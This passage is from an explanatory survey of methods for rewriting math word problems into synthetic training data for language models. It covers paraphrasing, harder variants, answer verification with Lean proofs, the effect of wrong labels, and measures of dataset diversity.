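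An easier version of the beef problem might ask for the cost of 3 pounds at $4 a pound, which is $12. A harder one might give James $60 and a 10% discount and ask how many whole 3-pound packs he can buy. Each pack costs $10.80 after the discount, so he can buy five and have $6 left. The seed's two multiplications no longer solve this problem, and the seed's answer and formula don't help check the new answer.

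After removing duplicates and possible copies of test questions, the team had 418,000 questions left. GPT-4 wrote the solutions. To control quality, the team trained two more models on GPT-4's judgments. One rated how difficult and clearly defined a question was, and the other rated each step of a solution. Reinforcement learning then used the product of the two scores as its reward.

The first WizardMath release scored below MetaMath, but the updated version of the paper reports 84.1% on GSM8K and 43.5% on MATH for the LLaMA-2 7B student, well above MetaMath. These scores don't isolate the effect of the harder questions, because WizardMath also used a stronger teacher and extra reinforcement learning.

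Code-running agents now do this kind of rewriting with more checks. *Code2Math* (Guo, Xie et al., 2026) describes a system in which one agent reads a seed and its solution and identifies the insight a solver needs. It then experiments in Python, perhaps by running simulations or searching for counterexamples, and writes a new problem whose key insight is harder to find. A second agent looks for flaws in the proposed solution. A third rates the new problem from 1 to 5 against the seed and rejects it if the only added difficulty is tedious calculation.

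The system can try up to 20 times for each seed. With Gemini 3 Pro as the underlying model, it failed an average of 1.56 times per accepted problem, and with Kimi K2 it failed 6.55 times, mostly because the solutions had flaws.

For the training experiment, the team rewrote 2,500 problems and had another model write solutions to the originals and the rewrites. They fine-tuned two student models, once on the originals alone and once on both sets. Adding the rewrites raised average accuracy on the AIME papers from 2024 to 2026 from 39.9% to 44.4% for Qwen3-8B, and from 55.6% to 60.2% for Qwen3-14B. The rewrites also increased the amount of training data, which may explain some of the gain.

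### Agents that rephrase, review and revise

The same division of labour can also be used for paraphrasing, a much more modest kind of rewrite. *AgenticMath* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4o-mini for every role. The system scores seed questions from GSM8K and MATH for complexity, information value and clarity, and drops those that average below 3 out of 5. It then writes six versions of each remaining question. A reviewer scores each version from 1 to 5 for clarity, completeness and solvability, and a reviser edits any that score below 4.5. The system discards versions still below 4.5 after three rounds.

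If a version of the beef problem says only that "beef costs $5.50", a reviewer might object that this could mean per pack or per pound. The reviser would then put "a pound" back.

GPT-4o-mini then solves each question, and a last round of scoring selects 15,000 of the new pairs. The system never uses the seeds' known answers, so it lacks the simple check that MetaMath used. The rewrites are also supposed to be harder while keeping the mathematical intent, and a harder version may have a different answer.

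The final set pairs the 15,000 selected questions with 15,000 seeds, all with GPT-4o-mini's solutions. Liu and colleagues trained four students on it. Mistral-7B averaged 35.8% across six tests, while a version of the model trained on about 400,000 MetaMath examples averaged 28.9%. Liu and colleagues credit careful quality control for the results, but their own ablation suggests a different explanation:

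| Stage added | Examples | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds only | 15,000 | 18.0 |
| New solutions | 30,000 | 34.7 |
| Seed filter | 29,000 | 34.9 |
| Rephrasing | 30,000 | 35.2 |
| Review and revision | 30,000 | 35.6 |
| Final scoring | 30,000 | 35.8 |

The teacher's new solutions to existing questions account for 16.7 of the 17.8 points, and filtering, rewriting and reviewing add the other 1.1. The benefit of MetaMath's paraphrases also comes mostly from the teacher's solutions.

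### Asking for a similar problem and taking a vote

OpenMathInstruct-2 has a much simpler recipe for new questions. Toshniwal and colleagues showed their large Llama teacher five seed questions, each paired with a similar question the team had written by hand, and then gave it a new seed to write a question from. In one example, Olivia has $23 and buys five bagels at $3 each. In the matching question, Aiden has $35 and buys eight pencils at $2 each and a notebook for $5. Both questions require working out how much money is left, but the second has an extra step. The team didn't prompt for harder questions, and the variety comes from randomness in the model's choice of words.

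A similar version of the beef problem might have Maria buy 6 sacks of rice that weigh 3 kilograms each, at $4 a kilogram. The seed problem doesn't provide the answer to this new question, so the Llama model solves each new question 32 times, and the most common final answer becomes the pseudo-label. If 27 attempts end in 72 and the other 5 reach various other answers, the stored answer is 72, and the 27 solutions that reached it can serve as training examples.

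Dropping questions on which the attempts disagreed lowered the student's score. With every question included, the team had 381,000 examples and the student reached 50.1% on their validation problems. Requiring at least 8 votes for the winning answer gave 49.2%, requiring 16 gave 44.4%, and requiring 24 left only 160,000 examples and gave 42.0%. The team therefore set no minimum. The test doesn't show that doubtful answers are harmless, because stricter thresholds also shrank the dataset and probably removed the most difficult questions first.

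Majority voting also cannot fix an ambiguous question. One of the team's handwritten examples gives Tom 50 marbles and Jerry 65, has them bet 20 each on a game, and asks how many they have left in total. If they are playing each other, the total stays at 115. If they both lose to someone else, it is 75. The vote would select one of these totals, and the stored answer would look as certain as any other.

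The finished dataset has 14 million question-solution pairs, about 11 million of them for the new questions. After fine-tuning on it, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model scored 67.8% on the MATH test, compared with 51.9% for Meta's instruction-tuned version. Part of the gap comes from concentrated math training, since Meta's version is a general assistant.

### Building problems from concepts

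All the methods so far start from a particular problem. *CogAtom* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) instead breaks the seed problems into pieces of reasoning, called "atoms", and combines these into new problems. GPT-4o solved about 9,400 existing problems and listed the atoms each solution needed, which gave 44,117 distinct atoms after merging near-duplicates. The beef problem would contribute something like "total cost is unit price times quantity".

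The team linked atoms that appear in the same solution and dropped very general ones such as equation substitution. A program then takes a random walk along the links, favouring atoms with fewer connections. Further steps add or swap atoms until there are ten that sensibly depend on one another. Chen and colleagues chose ten because, by their analysis, Olympiad problems usually combine eight to twelve concepts. A model writes a problem that needs all ten, another model screens it, and a strong teacher solves it, with no seed to supply an answer or a formula that could give one.

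Chen and colleagues compared CogAtom with several other methods by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 100,000 questions from each. On MATH-500, the student scored 69.0% with OpenMathInstruct questions, 73.8% with questions the team made using Evol-Instruct, and 75.0% with CogAtom questions. The lead over Evol-Instruct is only six questions out of 500. The student scored 83.0% with a second CogAtom set, but that set came from a model that writes much longer reasoning, which may explain the extra eight points better than the atoms do.

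The team also had two models answer questions from each source. The models agreed on 80.5% of OpenMathInstruct questions and 67.5% of CogAtom questions, which Chen and colleagues take as evidence that CogAtom's are harder. But two models may also disagree because a question is ambiguous or has no solution. On the 2024 AIME, where agreement was 50%, difficulty is the likelier explanation because people wrote the questions and fixed the answers in advance. There is no similar assurance that a problem assembled from ten atoms is clear and solvable.

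The table sets out the kinds of rewrite, including MetaMath's, with the failure to which each is most prone.

| Kind of rewrite | What it keeps | Source of the answer | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Story, numbers, steps | Inherited from the seed | New wording shifts the meaning |
| Backward question | Story and the relation between quantities | The hidden number | The rest of the question does not determine the hidden number |
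| New story | Numbers, steps | Inherited from the seed | The numbers do not suit the new setting |
| Irrelevant sentence | Everything else in the question | Inherited from the seed | The added sentence affects the answer after all |
| Filled template | Steps and most of the wording | Computed by a program | Implausible stories and repetitive steps |
| Edited program | Some of the steps | Computed by a program | The story does not match the program |
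| Harder version | Topic and some of the steps | Solved by a teacher | Ambiguous conditions or a wrong solution |
| Similar problem | Skill | Majority vote of a teacher's attempts | The vote settles on one reading of a flawed question |
| Combination of concepts | Skills from many seeds | Solved by a teacher | Conditions that do not fit together |

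## Whether a rewritten question still makes sense and has the right answer

A rewriting model can change the beef problem's "at $5.50 a pound" to "at $5.50 each", and the question will read just as well. James then pays 5 × 5.50 = $27.50. But the stored answer is still $110, so the grading program marks a student's correct solution wrong.

*RePro* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) judges a rewrite by three criteria. The question must be well defined, meaning it gives enough clear information to answer it. It must be feasible, meaning it has a solution consistent with its own conditions and basic facts about the world. Its stored answer must also be correct. A rewrite that fails any of these has drifted. The "$5.50 each" version is clear and solvable, but its stored answer is wrong.

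Backward questions can easily be ill defined. Suppose the seed question is how many 40-seat buses 100 students need. The answer is 3. The backward question is how many students need 3 of these buses, and any number from 81 to 120 fits.

An infeasible question can be harder to notice because the arithmetic may still work. Zhou and colleagues ran VarBench, an earlier method that turns each problem into a template with a small program that computes the answer. One resulting question stated that a week has 8 days and asked how many hours a week has. A program can multiply 8 by 24 and store 192 without raising an error.

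### What the answer-matching filter removes

MetaMath's answer-matching filter covers all three criteria with one check that takes little compute. If a teacher model reads "$5.50 each" in a paraphrase correctly, it gets 27.50 instead of the original answer, 110, and the program drops the paraphrase.

The teacher's success rates that Yu and colleagues reported, 80.74% on the original questions and 76.30% on the paraphrases, give a rough idea of how many paraphrases changed their answer. Suppose that a share c of the paraphrases now has a different answer. Assume also that rewording makes no sound question harder, and that the teacher never reaches the seed's answer by luck on an altered question. All the matches then come from sound paraphrases, which the teacher solves at the original rate:

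(1 − c) × 80.74 = 76.30, so c = 1 − 76.30 ÷ 80.74 ≈ 0.055

On these assumptions, about 5.5% of the paraphrases changed their answer, but both assumptions are doubtful. If rewording makes sound questions slightly harder, the true share is lower and could be close to zero. The share is higher if altered questions sometimes lead to the old answer anyway, and a one-in-five chance of that would raise it to about 7.3%.

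Based on the same figures, the filter discards 23.7% of paraphrases when each gets one attempt. Under the two assumptions, 5.5 percentage points of that are altered questions and 18.2 are sound questions that the teacher got wrong, so the filter discards more than three sound paraphrases for every altered one.

Most of the lost questions are hard ones. *DART-Math* (2024) examines the part of MetaMathQA that pairs unchanged MATH questions with new solutions. Because these questions had not been rewritten, every missing one was a real loss, not a bad rewrite that had been removed. More than half of the questions at the hardest level were missing, and that level supplied only 10.5% of the examples, although it is the largest in the original training set.

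More attempts would recover many of them. In the same study, DeepSeekMath models eventually reached the right answer on more than 99% of MATH-500 questions. But extra attempts also weaken the filter for rewritten questions, because a teacher model that attempts an altered question often enough may produce the old answer by chance.

Stricter filters make the bias against harder problems worse. *FLAMES* (2025) compares six ways to filter synthetic problems. The strictest keeps a problem only if three solutions all reach the same answer, while another keeps every problem with its first solution. The paper warns that strict filters may also remove sound problems, especially harder ones. This fits a result from Toshniwal and colleagues, whose student model scored lower when they required more votes for each pseudo-label.

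### Errors that pass the filter

Some faulty questions produce the expected answer. If the bus problem had 120 students, the backward version would still have forty possible answers, but a solver would probably assume full buses and answer 120, which matches the hidden number. A rewrite can also give the answer away. If the backward beef problem asked for x packs but mentioned that James put all 5 in the freezer, the teacher would get it right every time.

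Zhao and colleagues added a verifier model to check for both faults. For each backward question, it either gives an answer, flags that no unique answer exists, or flags that the text leaks the hidden number. If it gives an answer, a program compares that answer with the hidden number. This catches more than a plain filter does, but it relies on the verifier detecting that another number, such as 81, would also have worked.

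Errors that the rewriter and solver share are harder to catch. *FormInv* (2026) checked by hand 40 groups of questions from MathCheck, a test with paraphrases written by GPT-4-Turbo, and found four paraphrases that changed the meaning. In one original question, Grace weighs 125 and Alex weighs 2 less than four times that, or 498. The paraphrase says Alex weighs "twice as much less 2 than twice the doubled weight" of Grace, which on the standard reading is 998. In another, "four times as old as" became "four times more than", which strictly means five times.

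An automatic check that compared several models' answers flagged none of the four, because the models still gave the answers to the original questions. An answer-matching filter would have kept them for the same reason. The "four times more" case may be fairly harmless, since many people use the phrase to mean four times as much. The garbled sentence about Alex is worse, because a student model trained on it learns to ignore what the question says.

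### Asking a model to judge the question

A filter can also use a model to judge whether each question is sound, as the reviewer in AgenticMath does. *MathDebugger* (2025) tests this skill on 2,000 sound questions and 2,000 faulty ones, with 500 faulty questions for each of four types of error. The faulty questions started from GSM8K and MATH seeds. In the February 2025 version, called MathClean, the best model classified about 77% of the questions correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

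A judge that is right 77% of the time is not much use when most questions are sound. If 5% of a batch of 10,000 rewrites were faulty, and the judge recognised faulty and sound questions equally well, it would catch 385 of the 500 faulty questions but also reject 2,185 of the 9,500 sound ones. The faulty share would fall from 5% to about 1.5%, but almost a quarter of the sound questions would be lost.

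People find the task difficult too. Two trained annotators labelled every item in *MathDebugger*. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was at least 0.87 on the simpler material but as low as 0.72 on the harder material, and experts settled the remaining disputes. *Let's Verify Math Questions Step by Step* (2025) breaks the judgment into five stages. Experts labelled synthetic questions at each stage and marked the first stage that each faulty question failed.

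Newer models are probably better judges, but it is hard to tell by how much. Guo and colleagues had GPT-5.2 recheck the harder problems that Code2Math's own verifier had accepted. It approved all 98 problems from Gemini 3 Pro but rejected 16 of the 90 from Kimi K2, nearly a fifth. This check also relies on one model to judge another, though, and both may make the same mistakes.

### Answers with machine-checked proofs

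Zhou and colleagues required a proof of each answer because they wanted firmer evidence that it was right. They built RePro to make new versions of test questions, but the same checks would suit training data.

In one of the seed questions, James pays $5 for 2 notebooks of 50 pages each, and the task is to find the cost per page in cents. Qwen3-Max, a large model, rewrites the question without solving it. In the rewrite, a student buys 4 sketchbooks of 80 sheets each for $16, and the task is to find the cost per sheet in cents. Qwen3-Max then checks the rewrite for ambiguity, contradictions and unrealistic conditions.

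A smaller model translates the question into Lean, a programming language for mathematical statements and proofs. The Lean statement here is that (16 × 100) / (4 × 80) = 5. The model has to supply the 5 itself. If it supplied a wrong number, the statement would be false and have no proof.

Another small model tries up to three times to write a proof, and Lean checks every step. A model then copies the answer from the verified proof, without further calculation, and checks that it is the quantity the question asks for. The system discards any question that fails at any stage.

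The team compared RePro with three earlier methods. Auto-Dataset writes new questions similar to the seed, ITD rewrites the text but is meant to keep the calculation, and VarBench changes the numbers and computes the answer with a program. A method's yield is the percentage of seeds for which it produced a rewrite.

| Method | Correct answers, GSM8K | Yield, GSM8K | Correct answers, MATH | Yield, MATH |
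|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-Dataset | 87.10% | 100% | 79.99% | 100% |
| ITD | 89.11% | 100% | 81.15% | 100% |
| VarBench | 95.14% | 99.60% | 87.36% | 58.76% |
| RePro | 100% | 88.31% | 100% | 59.16% |

Most of the faults in the earlier methods were wrong answers. At least 93% of the questions they produced were well defined and feasible on both datasets. For Auto-Dataset and ITD, the share of correct answers fell from around 90% on the two easiest levels of MATH to between 75% and 80% on the two hardest, while the share of sound questions stayed roughly level.

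These error rates are approximate. ITD's share of correct answers was 89.11% across all the GSM8K seeds but 81.05% on those that RePro managed to rewrite. A single batch of rewrites could not produce both figures, because the second group contains 88% of the seeds and would have more wrong answers than the whole set. The figures presumably come from different batches, in which case the error rates can vary by several points between batches.

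RePro's 100% is partly true by definition, since the team counts an answer as correct when it has a verified proof that matches the question. The team therefore had people check 600 of the questions that RePro kept, without seeing the proofs, and they found no errors. They also checked 600 questions from each of the other methods and agreed with the automatic verdict every time. Such complete agreement is surprising because trained annotators often disagree on this task, so it would be good to see another group repeat the result.

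Proof checking also discards more questions as the mathematics gets harder. RePro kept 92.2% of its candidates at the easiest level of MATH but only 33.7% at the hardest, and it produced nothing in a trial on 30 problems from the 2025 AIME. The small proving model limits the yield because it often fails to prove true statements, so a stronger prover should help.

### What Lean does not check

Lean guarantees that the proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the formal statement means the same as the English question. If the model translated "a pound" as "a pack", Lean would accept a proof that 5 × 5.50 = 27.50, even though the correct answer is 5 × 4 × 5.50 = 110.

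Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this and use a model to screen for mismatches. The model compares the question with the Lean statement three times, and the system drops the question unless all three verdicts are "consistent". But the model runs at temperature zero, where it nearly always gives the same output for the same input, so the second and third comparisons add little.

A proving model can also alter the statement it is supposed to prove. In one problem, a landlord collects $350 a month from each of four tenants and spends $1,100 a month, for a yearly profit of 12 × $300 = $3,600. An alternative prover the team tested replaced the 3,600 in the statement with 3,600 ÷ 12, which made the statement false, so Lean rejected the proof. If the prover had instead changed it to another true statement and proved that, Lean would have accepted the proof, and only the final comparison with the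 question could have caught the change.

Even experts make translation mistakes. *ReForm* (2025) describes a human-written Lean entry in ProofNet, a collection of formal statements, that turned √11 into 11 and "degree at most 80" into "degree less than 80". For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), the team translated and reviewed 50 research theorems by hand. Audits by Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 then found mistakes in 11 of the translations. Grade-school arithmetic is far easier to translate than research mathematics, so RePro's error rate should be much lower on GSM8K, but the only direct evidence is the RePro team's own human check.

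### How much wrong answers harm training

Whether this checking is worthwhile depends on how much harm wrong answers do. Toshniwal and colleagues tested this for supervised fine-tuning on a teacher model's solutions to MATH training problems. They made 10%, 20%, 40% or 80% of the solutions bad, in datasets of 64,000 to about a million examples. In one version, the bad solutions were the teacher's failed attempts. In the other, they were correct solutions paired with the wrong questions.

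With at least 256,000 examples, the student model's performance fell little or not at all when 20% of the solutions were bad. Even 40% did little harm when the bad solutions were mismatched. The team also used models to find and delete solutions with faulty reasoning, which removed between 6% and 12% of the data but did not meaningfully improve performance.

This reassuring result may not carry over to rewritten questions. The experiment used only 6,500 different questions, so a dataset of 256,000 examples had about 40 solutions for each one. When a solution was bad, the dataset usually also had good solutions to the same question. But when a rewritten question has a wrong pseudo-label, every solution the filter keeps for it ends in that wrong answer.

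In reinforcement learning the stored answer decides the reward, so one would expect wrong answers to do more harm. But an influential earlier study reported that a model trained entirely on wrong answers came within 5% of one trained on correct answers. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) examined 20 of those supposedly wrong answers and found that 8 were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the checking program had failed to recognise a correct answer written in a different form.

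Zhu and Kang cleaned the dataset with GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5, removing 16.4% of it. They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mixtures of right and wrong answers. Accuracy was 1.5% lower than with clean data when 10% of the answers were wrong, and the gap grew steadily to 9.8% when all of them were wrong. They found no safe threshold for wrong answers. Five alternative training algorithms, some designed to cope with errors, did no better than the standard one when half the answers were wrong.

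A month later, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) reported more optimistic results in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* They replaced a chosen share of the correct answers with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. In most of their settings, training with up to 30% wrong answers gave results close to those from clean data. Qwen models learning mathematics or science kept improving even at 70%, while Llama models got worse at 50% and above. They attribute the difference to how much relevant material a model saw in its original training. Llama fitted wrong answers almost as quickly as right ones, which suggests that it was memorising them.

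The two studies disagree less than their titles imply. Rahman and colleagues mostly tested whether a model still improves, while Zhu and Kang measured how far it falls short of one trained on clean data. A loss of 1.5% could easily count as "close", but it matters for rewriting because many of the reported gains are only a point or two. The error rates that Zhou and colleagues measured on MATH, between about 13% and 20%, are in the range where Zhu and Kang saw losses.

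The kind of error probably matters as much as the number of errors. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) points out that a wrong stored answer can only mislead a model that sometimes produces it. If the stored answer to the beef problem were 8,341, no attempt would match it, and the question would be wasted. If it were 27.50, every attempt that confused pounds with packs would earn a reward, and training would reinforce the confusion. The stored answers to drifted rewrites tend to be of the second kind, because they come from plausible misreadings.

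Random answers can do harm in large numbers, however. When Zhu and Kang replaced every answer with a random whole number, the trained model did between 6.7% and 27.8% worse than before training, perhaps because the only attempts rewarded were those that matched by chance.

None of these experiments trained a model on drifted rewrites in known proportions. The closest test is Zhu and Kang's, on the different task of turning English questions into database queries. Human annotators had made the mistakes in that data, and ambiguous wording was a common cause. Zhu and Kang checked 600 training examples and corrected 372. Models trained on the corrected set scored 5.7% to 12.1% higher than models trained on the original.

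## Variety of questions: how it is measured and what it adds

A teacher model could rewrite the beef problem 10,000 times, changing only the names, goods and numbers, and get every answer right. The resulting set would have high volume, which is the number of questions, and would be close to its reference set, GSM8K. But it would have almost no variety, which is the number of different kinds of problem, because a student could solve every question with the same two multiplications. Checking questions one at a time cannot catch this form of drift, since each question may be sound.

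### Distance from the old examples

Yu and colleagues used a quantity called diversity gain to measure how much variety new data adds to a training set. It relies on an embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings, so the distance between two embeddings is a rough measure of how much the texts differ. For each new example, the team found the closest example already in the set and squared the distance between them. Diversity gain is the average of these squares:

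d<sub>gain</sub> = (1/M) Σ<sub>i</sub> min<sub>j</sub> ‖f(x<sub>i</sub>) − f(x<sub>j</sub>)‖²

Here M is the number of new examples, x<sub>i</sub> is a new example, x<sub>j</sub> is an old one, and f(x) is an example's embedding.

Suppose embeddings have only two numbers and the old examples lie at (0, 0) and (1, 0). A new example at (0, 0.1) has a squared distance of 0.01 from the nearest old example, and another at (1, 0.7) has a squared distance of 0.49. The diversity gain is the average, (0.01 + 0.49) ÷ 2 = 0.25. If both new examples were at (1, 0.7), the gain would rise to 0.49 even though the second would be a copy of the first, because the formula doesn't compare new examples with each other.

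MetaMath uses diversity gain to explain why adding more solutions stopped helping. Its student model had almost stopped improving after training on 80,000 new solutions to the GSM8K seed questions, nearly eleven per question. Another 20,000 solutions had a diversity gain of only 0.05 and barely raised accuracy, while 20,000 backward questions raised it by more than two points.

Yu and colleagues report a correlation of 0.972 between diversity gain and the improvement in accuracy. The reported figure is based on only four points, one for each kind of data they added. The two forward kinds, new solutions and paraphrases, improved accuracy slightly, and the two backward kinds improved it a lot. Simply scoring forward data as 0 and backward data as 1 gives a higher correlation with the same improvements, 0.991. The correlation with diversity gain therefore adds little to the finding that backward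 questions helped more, and it's weak evidence that embedding distance can rank datasets in general.

### Seven seeds or seven thousand

Wang, Manole and colleagues (July 2026), in *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text*, varied the number of seed questions while keeping the total number of questions almost fixed. They made seven synthetic datasets, each about as large as the GSM8K training split, by having a model rewrite a sample of the training problems. The first dataset used 0.1% of the problems (about seven) with 999 rewrites of each, and the last used 10% (about 750) with 9 rewrites of each. The other five used 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 5%, with 499, 199, 99, 49 and 19 rewrites per seed. Every dataset also included its seeds.

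GPT-4.1 wrote the new questions, following a prompt to create a similar problem with creative names and contexts. In one of the prompt's examples, Natalia selling hair clips became Ryan selling chewing gum. GPT-5.2 wrote the solutions. Whenever an answer was not a positive whole number, GPT-5.4 changed the numbers in the question. In one question, six coworkers splitting a lunch bill owed $6.58 each, so GPT-5.4 lowered the prices of the juice and pasta to make each share $6.

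The team compared each dataset with a reference set made up of one rewrite of each GSM8K training problem. They left out the originals because the human-written style of GSM8K would make every synthetic set look distant, whatever mathematics it contained.

They gave each dataset two scores, both based on distances between embeddings. Let N be the average distance from a new question to the nearest reference question, and let κ be the average distance between two reference questions drawn at random. Fidelity, their measure of closeness, is

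F = exp(−N/κ)

Fidelity is 1 when every new question coincides with a reference question, and it falls as the new questions move away. It is also 1 when all the new questions coincide with the same reference question, so the team needed a second distance, W. To get W, they matched the new questions to the reference questions in the cheapest way that gives every reference question an equal share. Mathematicians call this the Wasserstein distance. Diversity is

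D = exp(−(W − N)/κ)

If the new questions cover the reference set evenly, sharing them out moves them no farther than sending each to its nearest neighbour, so W equals N and D is 1.

Suppose two reference questions lie at 0 and 1 on a line. Two random draws, which may pick the same question twice, are 0.5 apart on average, so κ = 0.5. If a new set has two questions that both lie at 0, then N = 0 and fidelity is 1. But matching the new questions to the reference questions in equal shares means moving one of them from 0 to 1, so W = 0.5 and diversity D = exp(−1) ≈ 0.37. If the new questions lie at 0.1 and 1.1 instead, N and W are both 0.1. Fidelity drops to exp(−0.2) ≈ 0.82 and diversity rises to 1.

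Before using the scores on math, Wang and colleagues tested them on Wikipedia articles and academic papers already labeled by topic. As they added topics to a dataset, the diversity score rose steadily in all ten collections, while fidelity mostly stayed level. When they replaced topics with unrelated ones, fidelity fell.

The team fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on each of the seven math datasets and tested it on GSM8K. The diversity score had a correlation of 0.973 with the model's accuracy (p < 0.001). Fidelity had a correlation of −0.670 with accuracy, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.099). The fidelity result is inconclusive because there were only seven datasets and the team designed them to have similar fidelity.

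The datasets in the diversity experiment differed mainly in their number of seeds, so any quantity that rises with the number of seeds would track accuracy. The experiment is therefore good evidence that more seeds help, but weaker evidence that the diversity score could rank datasets that differ in other ways.

The reference set, with one rewrite of every seed, trained a better student than the original GSM8K training split did, and the same was true for a 3-billion-parameter student. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that variety produced the improvement, since the reference set contains no original GSM8K questions. But GPT-5.2 wrote all the solutions in the reference set, while people wrote those in the original split. In MetaMath's tests, replacing human-written solutions with model-written ones raised scores by more than ten points on its own. Training on GPT-5.2's solutions to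 the original questions would have separated the two effects, but the team did not report such a run.

A developer with a fixed number of rewrites does best to spread them over as many seeds as possible. The 9 extra rewrites of each of 750 seeds helped less than one rewrite of each of the other 6,700 or so. The experiment doesn't show that many rewrites per seed do harm once all the seeds are in use, as in MetaMath. It also covers only one kind of rewrite, the similar problem. Backward questions or added steps might make extra rewrites of a seed more useful. Yeo and colleagues found that their student improved with each additional prompt they used to make rewrites, up to four, although each prompt also added questions.

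### When the wording varies and the mathematics doesn't

Embedding measures can count a change of story as a change of mathematics. The beef problem and its paint version, for example, have different stories but the same solution. The measures can also rate two questions as similar when their solutions differ. Changing "$5.50 a pound" to "$5.50 each" barely alters the wording, but it reduces the solution from two multiplications to one.

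Jung, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Prismatic Synthesis*, tested whether this matters for training. They had a model write math problems from a seed and a persona, a short description of an imaginary person, used to steer the story. One dataset of 100,000 problems used 10,000 seeds and only 100 personas, so its problems varied widely in reasoning. The other used 100 seeds and 10,000 personas, so its problems varied widely in topic and phrasing. The team trained student models on equal-sized samples from each, tested them on seven benchmarks unlike the seeds, and reported scores as a percentage of a reference model's.

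| Dataset | Embedding score, 10,000 examples | Student's score, 10,000 examples | Student's score, 50,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many seeds, few personas | 22.0 | 54.8 | 63.5 |
| Few seeds, many personas | 24.5 | 38.2 | 42.1 |

The second dataset scored as more varied on the embedding measure, but the student trained on it did much worse. Using five times as many of its examples raised the student's score by only four points.

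Yeo and colleagues' data show a milder version of the same problem. They made ten rewrites of each of 100 seed questions and measured the average embedding distance between rewrites of the same seed. It was 0.37 when the rewrites were made by editing a program and 0.07 when they were made directly in words. For a problem about Liza buying butter for cookies, the direct rewrites all kept Liza, the butter and the cookies, while the program-based rewrites changed the characters, the objects and some of the mathematics. Measured variety differed fivefold, but the student's average accuracy differed by only about two points. Much of the extra distance probably came from the new characters and objects.

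One way to avoid this problem is to count skills instead of comparing texts. *SPARQ* (2025) labels each problem with the skills its solution requires, such as algebra or polynomial factoring, and counts the distinct skills in the set. It would thus treat the beef and paint problems as alike if the labels were accurate. But a plain count ignores how often each skill appears, so a set with 9,999 unit-price problems and one factoring problem gets the same credit for factoring as a balanced set.

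Jung and colleagues propose a measure based on training itself. For each example, they calculate the gradient, which is the direction in which training on that example would push a model's parameters. They use a small model with half a billion parameters, so this is fairly cheap. Two questions with different stories and the same solution steps should push the parameters in similar directions. The team then builds a table of the similarities between all pairs of gradients, divides it by the number of examples, and computes

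G-Vendi = exp(−Σ<sub>i</sub> λ<sub>i</sub> log λ<sub>i</sub>)

where the λ<sub>i</sub> are the table's eigenvalues, numbers that describe how its contents spread over independent directions. The result works roughly as a count of the truly different examples. Two examples with identical gradients score 1, and two with unrelated gradients score 2. If their similarity is 0.5, the eigenvalues are 0.75 and 0.25, and the score is about 1.75.

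To compare this with other measures, the team generated 1.5 million problems from GSM8K and MATH seeds, drew training sets of the same size but with different amounts of variety, and trained a Llama-3.2-1B student on each. The table shows how closely each measure's ranking of the 100,000-problem sets matched their ranking by the student's performance on the seven unseen benchmarks. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and −1 means the reverse order.

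| Measure | What it compares | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average perplexity | How surprising the text is to a model | −0.63 |
| Two-word entropy | The spread of word pairs | 0.74 |
| Embedding distance | Average distance between embeddings | 0.75 |
| Embedding Vendi | The formula above, applied to embeddings | 0.75 |
| Skill-set entropy | The spread of skills, labelled by a model | 0.81 |
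| G-Vendi | Gradients | 0.90 |

Embedding measures are useful but unreliable, and they fail most clearly when a method deliberately varies the stories. Word-based measures can also miss repeated question types, as they did with R-Zero, a system that trains on questions it generates itself. Nearest-neighbour measures, such as diversity gain, barely separate one large collection of math problems from another, because almost every question has a near-identical neighbour. For this reason, the MathAgent paper, which presents a system that generates problems without seeds, uses average similarity instead.

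On unseen benchmarks, Jung and colleagues found that a varied set of 10,000 problems often beat a less varied set of 100,000. On the GSM8K and MATH test questions, which resemble the seeds, size mattered more than variety. Very low variety still hurt, but above a certain level more variety did not necessarily help. Wang and colleagues also tested on GSM8K, and variety may have had such a strong effect in their experiment because hundreds of rewrites of a few dozen seeds probably fall below that level.

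Jung and colleagues found that simply generating more problems stopped improving their student models after about 50,000 to 100,000 examples. Personas helped with fewer than 5,000 examples, but performance then levelled off at the same accuracy as without them. The team then grouped the existing examples by gradient and kept a new problem only if it fell into one of the smaller groups. With this method, performance kept rising as the dataset grew to a million problems.

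Variety can conflict with correctness checks. When Yeo and colleagues had only about 100 seed questions, replacing each faulty rewrite with a simpler one from the same seed made the student worse. They attribute this to the loss of variety. With the full set of 1,500 seeds, the same procedure improved the student's accuracy by 1 to 1.5 points.

### Questions or solutions?

Ablations for MetaMath and AgenticMath both suggested that much of the gain from rewriting comes from the teacher's solutions. Comparing finished datasets cannot separate the effect of the questions from that of the solutions, because both change together. For example, *RV-Syn* (2025) reports that datasets of newly written problems train better students than datasets that augment existing problems, such as MetaMath's. It suggests that the augmented questions stay too close to the originals, but the newly written problems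 may also have had better solutions.

*MathAgent* (Yu, Rao and colleagues, April 2026) describes an experiment that held the solutions constant. Its method builds each problem from a graph of mathematical concepts and the logical relations between them. One agent proposes changes to the graph, a second criticises them, and a third decides when to stop. Another model then turns the graph into a question. These questions are not rewrites, but the experiment would work just as well for rewrites.

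The team trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 1,000 MathAgent problems and compared it with models trained on LIMO and s1K, two small, carefully selected datasets of existing problems. They then had Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct write one solution to every question in every set and repeated the comparison. This second round also included problems from NuminaMath, a large public collection, and Magpie, a method that simply prompts a model for questions. The scores are averages over eight math tests.

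| Source of questions | Each dataset's own solutions | Same model's solutions |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 38.2 | 38.2 |
| NuminaMath | – | 41.1 |
| Magpie | – | 41.5 |
| s1K | 44.1 | 43.0 |
| LIMO | 44.6 | 43.2 |
| MathAgent | 48.4 | 45.4 |

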